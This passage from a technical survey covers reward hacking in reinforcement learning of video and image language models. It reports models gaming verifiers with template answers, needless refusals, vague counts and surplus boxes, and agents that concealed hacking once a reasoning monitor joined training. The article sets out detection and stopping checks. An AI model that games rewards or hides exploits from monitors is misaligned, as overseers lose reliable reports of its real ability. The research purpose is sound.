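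Training without the bonus lowered Video-R1's accuracy on all six of its tests, by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Oddly, the bonus helped least on TempCompass, which tests temporal perception, and most on Video-MME, a general test. Feng and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-VL-72B to check responses for temporal reasoning, which it detected in 75.0% of responses after training with the bonus and 60.2% after training without it. But a model can write "first" and "then" without having followed the video's order. Comparing its accuracy on ordered and shuffled videos would have directly tested whether it used that order.

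Du and colleagues point out a more basic problem, which is that GRPO's normalisation can remove the bonus because every correct response in a group receives the same amount. Rewards of 1.3, 0, 0 and 1.3, for example, give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1. The bonus can have an effect only when a group contains at least three different rewards. Suppose one correct answer also earns Video-R1's length bonus, so that the rewards are 1.2, 1, 0 and 0. Adding 0.3 to both correct answers changes their advantages from +1.17 and +0.81 to +1.14 and +0.85, which hardly encourages the model to attend to order. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, the bonus would still affect the advantages and would give more weight to questions on which order seems to help.

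Du and colleagues retrained Qwen3-VL-4B with several methods on the same data.

| Training | DyBench, pairs | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 62.2% |
| GRPO | 48.2% | 62.1% |
| GRPO with twice as many rollouts | 50.2% | 62.3% |
| T-GRPO | 49.8% | 63.4% |
| CRPO | 54.8% | 63.0% |

T-GRPO beat ordinary GRPO on both tests, but it also generates extra responses. When that extra generation went to more ordinary rollouts instead, GRPO did slightly better on DyBench. The rule is still used, though. *Reasoning as Intersection* (2026) adopts it with ties included, and *Incentivizing Temporal-Awareness in Egocentric Video Understanding Models* (2026) compares the model's responses with a single answer to the shuffled video.

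CRPO, Du and colleagues' method, also trains the model on its responses to an altered video. A text model uses the question and its stored answer to predict whether mirroring or reversing the clip would change the answer. To earn the reward, a response to the altered clip must differ from the stored answer if the text model predicts a change, and match it otherwise. These rewards vary within a group, so normalisation doesn't remove them.

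The first rule is loose because it rewards any different answer, even one that is wrong for the altered clip. DyBench also uses reversed and mirrored clips, which gives CRPO an advantage. But CRPO also scored higher than T-GRPO, 62.7% to 57.0%, on pairs that join two events in a different order, a type of pair its training never included.

### A penalty for ignoring the order

Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, used a penalty instead of a bonus and followed the model's behavior throughout training. The model was Qwen3-VL-8B. With $a = 1$ for a correct answer and $f = 1$ for the right format (0 otherwise), the reward is

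$$r = 0.9\,a + 0.1\,f - \lambda h$$

Here $h$ is 1 if the answer is correct and stays the same when the frames are shuffled, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Xu measured how often the answer stayed the same after shuffling on 640 five-option questions, none from the training data, about the order or progression of events.

Without a penalty, this share stayed at about 0.75 to 0.78 until step 16, then rose to 0.91 by around step 24. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve. With $\lambda = 1$, the share climbed to 0.89, then fell to 0.67. With $\lambda = 2$, it fell to 0.48.

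Xu also applied a penalty of strength 1 for 50 steps, starting from three points in the run without a penalty. The share fell to 0.60 when the penalty began before the rise, ended at roughly 0.74 to 0.78 when it began during the rise, and stayed between 0.78 and 0.88 when it began afterwards. Xu concludes that a visual shortcut forms abruptly during training, and that a penalty works best before the shortcut has formed.

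The penalty clearly changed the model, but accuracy also fell sharply, from 0.82 without a penalty to 0.61 with $\lambda = 1$ and 0.55 with $\lambda = 2$. Xu interprets the drop as the loss of accuracy gained through the shortcut, leaving a core of answers based on the video. The paper reports the share of answers that were correct and unchanged, and the other shares in this table follow by subtraction.

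| Penalty strength | Correct, unchanged | Correct, changed | Wrong, unchanged | Wrong, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 4% | 13% | 5% |
| 1 | 47% | 14% | 20% | 19% |
| 2 | 38% | 17% | 10% | 35% |

The second column, which contains the answers the penalty should encourage, grew by 13 points, while the last column grew by 30. Most of the new sensitivity to shuffling therefore came from questions the model now got wrong even with the frames in order.

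The reward formula may explain why. With $\lambda = 1$, a correct answer in the right format gets a reward of 1.0 if shuffling the frames changes the answer and 0.0 if it doesn't, while a wrong answer gets 0.1. Suppose the garlic is visible in several frames and nothing else goes into the pan. The model should answer "garlic" whatever the frame order, but doing so gets a lower reward than answering "wine". If six of eight rollouts answer "garlic" with or without shuffling and two answer "wine", GRPO assigns the correct ones an advantage of −0.58 and the wrong ones +1.73. This reversal happens whenever $\lambda$ exceeds 0.9, and Xu tested no positive value below 0.9.

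The model could also avoid the penalty without following events. Shuffled frames jump from one scene to another, so it could learn to recognise the jumps and give a different answer when it sees them. It would then earn full reward for every correct answer on the ordered video, even if it found the answer in a single frame.

The share could also have risen from 0.75 to 0.91 because the model got better at recognising what the frames show, since answers a model is sure of tend to stay the same when the frames are shuffled. Xu reports accuracy only for the later plateau, which isn't enough to rule this out. The shuffled video still contains every frame, so showing that the model stopped using the video would take a test with no video.

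Even a model that follows order perfectly wouldn't change every answer when the frames are shuffled. If a question asks which of two events came first and each appears in one frame, a random shuffle leaves them in the original order half the time, so the ideal share of unchanged answers is about 0.5. For questions that don't depend on order, it is 1.

The evidence on timing is weaker than it looks. The run with $\lambda = 1$ had the penalty from the start, yet its share still rose to 0.89 before falling, so an early penalty did not reliably prevent the rise. That run lasted 150 steps, while the late penalty was applied for only 50, so a longer late penalty might have been just as effective. Xu acknowledges that the study covers one model and one kind of penalty, and only the setting without a penalty had a second seed.

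A better test would change only the order of events and keep the question, the options, the number of frames and the objects in view the same. Swapping two events is safer than shuffling because the tester knows the new correct answer. Half of the questions should depend on the order of events and half should not, and the tester should score the model on both the original and the reordered video for each question, so that it gains nothing by changing its answer whenever a video looks odd. Editing the original too, for example by adding similar cuts, would keep the model from using the cuts to tell which video was reordered.

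To compare rewards, the designer should also keep the same training questions, number of generated responses and number of steps, and repeat each run with several seeds. For Xu's penalty, the first values to try are below 0.9, where a correct answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

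## Detecting and limiting reward hacking

Designers can run the same kinds of test during training to help tell whether a rising reward comes from better answers or from exploiting the reward rule. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this question in a controlled experiment with still images. Their rates may not hold for video models, but designers can apply their measures to a video run.

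### A controlled experiment on images

In the main task, the model sees an image and a question and has to decide whether to answer or refuse. Given a photo of a kitchen knife, for instance, it should explain how to sharpen the knife but refuse to explain how to hurt someone with it. The team took Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, gave each some SFT, and then trained them on 649 questions with one of three rewards:

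- The outcome-only reward scores the decision to answer or refuse and ignores what the answer says.
- The answer-aware reward also gives credit for words shared with a reference response.
- The evidence-aware reward adds points for naming things on a stored list of what the image shows, and subtracts points for words found neither on that list nor in the reference.

Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model, labelled each response to 320 test questions as hacking or not. Yao and colleagues describe three forms of failure. In decision hacking, the tested model refuses harmless questions. In evidence hacking, it mentions visual details without having checked them against the image. In reward-form hacking, it gives the same template answer whatever the image shows.

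The referee gave each response only one label, so there are no separate rates for the three forms. Its instructions describe needless refusals, templates and generic answers, but not invented evidence, so the hacking rates below are a poor measure of evidence hacking.

### Separating new failures from old ones

The reward hacking rate (RHR) is the share of responses that the referee labels as hacking. It includes failures that the model already had after SFT. To isolate those that reinforcement learning causes, Yao and colleagues define the newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR). This is the hacking rate among the questions on which the new response earns a higher training reward than the SFT model's response:

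$$\text{NRFR} = P(\text{hacking} \mid r_{\text{RL}} > r_{\text{SFT}})$$

If NRFR is higher than RHR, they conclude that training actively creates failures. The following made-up example has 100 questions.

| SFT response | Response after reinforcement learning | Questions | Reward rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Hacking | 10 | 10 |
| Hacking | Hacking | 30 | 20 |
| Hacking | Acceptable | 15 | 5 |
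| Acceptable | Acceptable | 45 | 15 |

Training created 10 hacking responses and repaired 15, so RHR fell from 45% to 40%. The reward rose on 50 questions, and 30 of those responses are hacking, so NRFR is 60%, which by the paper's criterion means that training created failures. NRFR is high because it counts a hacking response even if the SFT model had failed in the same way. On 20 of those 30 questions, training only made an old failure score higher, perhaps by shortening a needless refusal.

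NRFR is still useful, because a high value means the reward reinforces hacking. To count new failures, though, a designer should look at the first row after the referee has labeled both models' responses.

Two other measures compare the models directly by having the referee score both responses from 0 to 10. The reward-oracle gap is the average change in this score, and the worse rate is the share of questions where the score fell. With the outcome-only reward, the 2B model's average score fell by 0.98 points while its reward rose, which is better evidence that training did damage.

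### Model size and answer checking

The table gives the reward hacking rate for each model and reward.

| Model | Outcome only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware, by keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less under every reward, although the last increase, from 8B to 32B, made almost no difference under the outcome-only reward. Checking the answer helped at every size and turned the average change in the referee's score from negative to positive. Even at 32B, however, 26.4% of responses were worse than before reinforcement learning, compared with 54.9% under the outcome-only reward.

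Yao and colleagues deliberately built the outcome-only reward to favour refusal. On a risky question, refusing earns +3 and answering −3. On a harmless one, refusing earns −1.5 and answering +1.5. If the model thinks a question is risky with probability $p$, refusing pays more when

$$3p - 1.5(1-p) > -3p + 1.5(1-p)$$

which means whenever $p$ exceeds one third. In the training set, 36% of the questions are risky. A model that ignored every image and question would therefore earn slightly more by always refusing (+0.12 on average) than by always answering (−0.12). A model that can tell the two kinds apart earns about +2.04, so one likely reason why larger models hacked less is that they were less often unsure.

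The reward also subtracts 0.01 per word and doesn't depend on the content. A helpful 100-word answer to a harmless question scores 0.6, while an empty six-word reply scores 1.54. That may explain why the 32B model got worse on more than half of the questions even though the referee labelled only 18.3% of its responses as hacking. These results show how badly a crude reward can fail, but they don't show how often a typical reward fails.

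When the team added ambiguous questions to both the training and test sets, hacking rose by another three to six points under the first two rewards, for the models whose rates they report. Because the test set changed too, the increase may not come from training alone. For these questions, the outcome-only reward gives +2 for refusing and +0.5 for answering, although the reference response is an answer with a safety note, so the reward was bound to conflict with the referee's judgments.

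The referee can also distort the rates. Suppose it catches 90% of hacking responses but wrongly flags 10% of acceptable ones. A measured rate of 42.6% then corresponds to a true rate of 41%, but a measured 11.9% corresponds to only 2.4%, so the lowest rates in the table are the least certain. The referee is also given the reference response, and the answer-aware reward trains the model to share words with that response, so some of the improvement from answer checking may reflect a closer resemblance to the reference. Having people label a few hundred responses from each model would show how large these effects are.

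### Checking evidence by keyword or by judge

Adding keyword evidence to the answer-aware reward raised the hacking rate at all four sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 points. For another task, answering questions about charts, Yao and colleagues added a judge model's rating of whether the response was based on the image, which lowered the rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only if the verifier is reliable.

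That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment changed the task along with the verifier. The judge might have helped less on the safety questions, and keywords might have done no harm on charts, where the evidence is often a printed number. Qwen3-VL-235B was both the chart judge and the referee, so training may have taught the model to produce responses that this referee scores highly. The differences of 2.2 to 3.4 points are also small, amounting to only 7 to 11 responses on 320 questions. A fair comparison would test both verifiers on both tasks and use a referee from another company.

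The team attributes the keyword result to models naming objects just to collect points. Another possible explanation is that the penalty for words on neither list pushed the models towards vague or copied wording. Naming everything on the evidence list adds at most 0.75 to the reward, while using words on neither list subtracts up to 1.6, even if they are correct. Suppose the lists for the cooking video contain "garlic" and "pan" and the model writes "cloves" and "skillet". If four of its ten content words are such synonyms, it loses 0.64, nearly as much as the whole evidence bonus. The judge version replaces both the bonus and the penalty, so the results can't separate the two explanations.

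Leaving evidence unchecked is also risky. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) reports that models trained by SFT on responses tied to the image can still start giving fluent but unsupported answers during reinforcement learning. Its verifier, Argos, selects a suitable check for each response, such as string matching or a teacher model.

### Does the algorithm matter?

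Yao and colleagues compared GRPO with RLOO and DAPO under an extreme reward. One exact refusal sentence earned +5, any other response containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned +1, and everything else earned −1 (long responses lost more). RLOO compares each reward with the average of the group's other rewards and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with different clipping.

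| Model | GRPO | RLOO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 48–53% | 67–68% | 67.2% |
| 4B | 48–53% | 67–68% | 48.5% |
| 8B | 48–53% | 67–68% | 45.5% |

For GRPO and RLOO, the text gives only the range over all three sizes. The team recommends GRPO when the reward may be unreliable. But the reward here favours the refusal sentence on every question, so the algorithm that learns fastest looks worst, and GRPO raised the reward most slowly. Comparing the algorithms at equal reward would show whether GRPO resists hacking or learns less in the same time.

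The scale of the reward also matters. If one of eight rollouts finds the sentence and the others earn −1, its advantage is +2.65 under GRPO and +6 under RLOO. If all the rewards were ten times smaller, its advantage would still be +2.65 under GRPO but only +0.6 under RLOO. Most video systems use rewards between 0 and 1, and the algorithms could rank differently at that scale, so this comparison gives a designer little reason to choose one over another.

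### What happened in larger training runs

Developers of general models have met similar failures by accident. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes two models trained on many tasks, including video questions. In a pilot experiment that ran for more than 500 steps, a model learned to answer a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10", and a judge model accepted it. A video model could give the same answer when asked how many cloves of garlic a cook adds. A rule that requires a single number would reject this answer, and the developers do use rules for numeric answers where they can.

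In another of their runs, the verifier for science and mathematics was carefully tuned, but the verifiers for two groups of general image questions were weak. After step 150, the science reward stopped growing, and scores on science tests dropped sharply. The developers conclude that a single weak verifier can ruin training in every domain, but two were weak in this run, so it doesn't prove that one is enough. Designers who train on several tasks should still track held-out scores for each, because the damage may appear in a task with a sound reward.

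*VLM-R1* (2025) traced a failure to a detail of standard scoring code. The model had to draw boxes around the listed objects in a photo, and the lists included some objects that weren't there. The code skips any category that is absent from the labels for that photo, so boxes for absent objects cost nothing. The model learned to report every object on the list, often several times over. Its developers then multiplied the reward by

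$$\min\left(1, \frac{\text{number of true boxes}}{\text{number of predicted boxes}}\right)$$

If a photo contains two of five listed objects, a model that reports all five now gets at most 0.4.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Detection score (mAP) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 56.1% | 33.8% |
| Standard reward | 11.8 | 46.0% | 33.3% |
| With factor for surplus boxes | 21.1 | 67.3% | 43.8% |

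Training with the standard reward made the model worse, but adding one factor to the reward made it much better than before training. The hack was easy to detect because responses grew much longer during training. If the labels are incomplete, however, the added factor would penalize a model for finding a real object that the annotator missed.

A similar failure occurred in a video system. *OPERA* (2026) trains a model to locate a described object so that it can be outlined throughout a clip. The reward depends on whether the overlap between the predicted and true boxes reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the average reward reached about 0.75, but the test score was only 26.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the reward ended only slightly higher, at 0.80, but the test score was 53.3. The 0.3 threshold accepts oversized boxes. A box that contains the object but has three times its area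 has an overlap of 0.33, which passes at 0.3 but not at 0.5. A third threshold gave an even lower test score, about 21, so both higher and lower values need testing.

### Why new hacks keep appearing

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to three forces. The first is compression. A reward reduces everything the designer cares about to one number, so very different responses, such as a lucky guess and a careful observation, get the same score. The second is amplification. Training searches for whatever raises the score and favours the easiest way to do it. The third is co-adaptation. When the designer repairs the reward, the model adapts to the new version, and this process may settle on a blind spot that neither the designer nor the model corrects.

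This account explains why rare flaws become common during training and why a verifier that does well on a fixed test can still fail. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of mathematics verifiers, describes a small judge model, trained specially to check answers, that did well on a fixed set of them. When this judge supplied the reward, the model being trained learned to produce single symbols and gibberish, which often passed. The same judge without the special training did not fail in this way.

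The survey's account is less useful for predicting which flaw a model will find, or when. It also calls hacking inevitable, which is too strong as practical advice, since a one-line change more than reversed the loss in *VLM-R1*.

Two other studies, neither of which used video, suggest which verifier flaws to fix first. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that hacking increased when the same wrong response fooled the verifier on many prompts. Two repairs that removed equally many verifier errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart. Fixing a flaw that lets one phrase fool the verifier on 100 questions can therefore matter far more than fixing 100 unrelated errors.

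*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4B model on deliberately weakened verifiers while an exact verifier scored every rollout in the background. When the weakened verifier checked only whether the cited reasons were sufficient, the model padded its list of reasons. A video reward that checks only whether the selected frames are enough to answer the question gives the model the same incentive to select unnecessary frames.

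### Before a video run starts

The easiest check, which requires no training, is to write a few dozen simple programs that ignore the video and calculate each one's average reward on the training set. One program always picks option B, one gives the most common number, one gives the whole video as the interval, and one lists ten intervals. Others return an empty answer, repeat the question or write "a correct number". If any program's average reward is close to the untrained model's, the reward rule needs repair. The designer keeps the wrongly accepted responses as tests and reruns them after every change to the rule.

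A model can search for less obvious flaws in a reward. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which presents a large model trained to act as an agent, used agents to look for ways to cheat in each training environment and repaired the environments over several rounds. To test a video reward, one could give a language model the scoring program and a question without the video, and have it try to write responses that score well.

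Finally, the designer sets aside about 300 questions that never appear in training and checks their answers and intervals by hand. Each question gets a second version with a different correct response. For questions about order, an editor can swap two events. For temporal grounding, the editor need only insert 20 seconds of unrelated footage at the start, which moves every correct interval 20 seconds later. A model that relies on where events usually occur will fail to move its answer. The inserted length should vary, since footage at the start could become a cue.

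### What to log and how often to check

At every step, the program should record each reward separately for each task, because the sum can hide a fall in one of them. It should also log the length of responses, the number and length of predicted intervals, the number of tool calls, and the share of groups without signal. It should also track the share of responses that contain the most common answer or phrase, because a sudden rise can reveal a template before anyone thinks to look for it.

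Many teams also use KL divergence to track how far the model has drifted from its starting point. Wang and colleagues warn that it can stay low during serious hacking. To see why, suppose the model learns to add one particular word to every response, and the original model would have used it there 5% of the time. This adds $\ln 20$, or about 3, to the divergence of the whole response, which is only 0.01 per token in a response of 300 tokens.

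The held-out checks should be frequent at the start of training and continue to the end. In Xu's shuffling experiment, the share of unchanged answers jumped within about eight steps. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the verifier's rewards stayed close to those of a stronger model for about 450 steps, then diverged. A workable schedule for a 300-step run has four parts.

| When | Check | Purpose |
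|---|---|---|
| Every step | Logged figures | Finds changes in the form of responses |
| At the start, every 5 steps to step 50, then every 20 | 300 held-out questions, original and edited video | Shows whether answers follow the video |
| Every 50 steps | 200 rewarded rollouts, rated by a stronger model from another company | Finds responses that the reward wrongly accepts |
| At the start and every 100 steps | The held-out questions without video | Finds growing reliance on text |

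The check in the second row requires about 14,400 responses. If each training step uses 64 questions with eight rollouts per question, the run generates 153,600 responses, so the check adds about 9%. Using the same questions every time makes changes easier to detect, because accuracy around 60% can differ by up to eight points by chance between two separate samples of 300 questions.

People should also read at least 50 of the 200 rewarded rollouts while watching the videos. If 5% of rewarded responses exploit the rule, a sample of 50 will include at least one of them 92% of the time. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests automatic monitors that read three responses at each of 16 points in a run. At the same 5% rate, three responses would include a hack only 14% of the time, so a sample this small can show when a hack has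 become common but will usually miss when it began.

The model that rates these rollouts should not contribute to the reward. In an experiment with coding agents described by Wang and colleagues, a monitor that read the agents' written reasoning detected hacking well until the developers made the monitor part of training. Some agents then kept hacking but stopped mentioning it.

### When to stop

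*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) counts a model as hacking if responses that exploit the flaw outnumber correct ones, or if its accuracy falls below half of the original model's. This criterion works for comparing remedies over several runs, but it triggers far too late to serve as a stopping rule, since a model with 45% correct responses and 40% exploits would still pass.

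A designer should pause the run when any of these signs appears in two consecutive checks:

- The reward rises while accuracy on the held-out questions falls.
- The share of rewarded rollouts that the stronger model rejects has risen by more than five points since the start.
- Accuracy on the original videos rises but accuracy on the edited ones falls.
- Accuracy without video rises as fast as accuracy with it.
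- One task's held-out score drops while another task's reward climbs unusually fast.

The five-point limit is a starting value that a designer can adjust after seeing how much the figure varies in a healthy run. A sudden doubling of response length or the number of intervals justifies reading some rollouts immediately, though the cause may be harmless.

Once training is paused, the safest course is to repair the reward rule and resume from a checkpoint saved before the first sign of reward hacking. If training continues from the latest checkpoint, the repaired reward has to remove an exploit the model has already learned. Xu's penalty had less effect when it began after the jump, although those runs were short.

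### Remedies with evidence behind them

The table compares the remedies that come with measured results.

| Remedy | Source | Result | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter overlap threshold | *OPERA* | Test score rose from 26.7 to 53.3 | Video |
| Penalty for intervals that miss | Liu and colleagues, in VideoTemp-o3 | mIoU rose from 23.8% to 29.5% | Video |
| Penalty for answers that ignore frame order | Xu | Unchanged answers fell from 91% to 67%, accuracy from 82% to 61% | Video |
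| Factor for surplus boxes | *VLM-R1* | mAP rose from 11.8 to 21.1 | Images |
| Checking the answer as well as the decision | Yao and colleagues | Hacking fell from 42.6% to 25.5% at 2B | Images |
| Judge model for visual evidence | Yao and colleagues | Hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5% | Charts |
| No reward for confirmed hacks | *MiMo-V2.6* | Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% | Agent tasks |

Among the repairs, the first two and the factor for surplus boxes are the best to start with. They take a line or two of code, and each led to a much higher test score than the unrepaired reward did. All of them close a gap that the designers had already identified, so the reading and logging come before any repair. Xu's penalty lowered accuracy too much to recommend at the strengths tested.

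The last remedy can handle hacks that no simple rule describes. A grader reviews the rollouts in each group and sets the reward of any confirmed hack to 0 before the program computes the advantages. If the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0 and the second response is a hack, its advantage falls from +1 to −0.58, while that of the honest correct response rises from +1 to +1.73. *MiMo-V2.6* reports no run without this correction. Its figure of 2% also excludes hacks that the grader missed, which still earn the full reward. Designers who use such a grader for video should therefore give it the frames and keep the separate checks by people and by another model.
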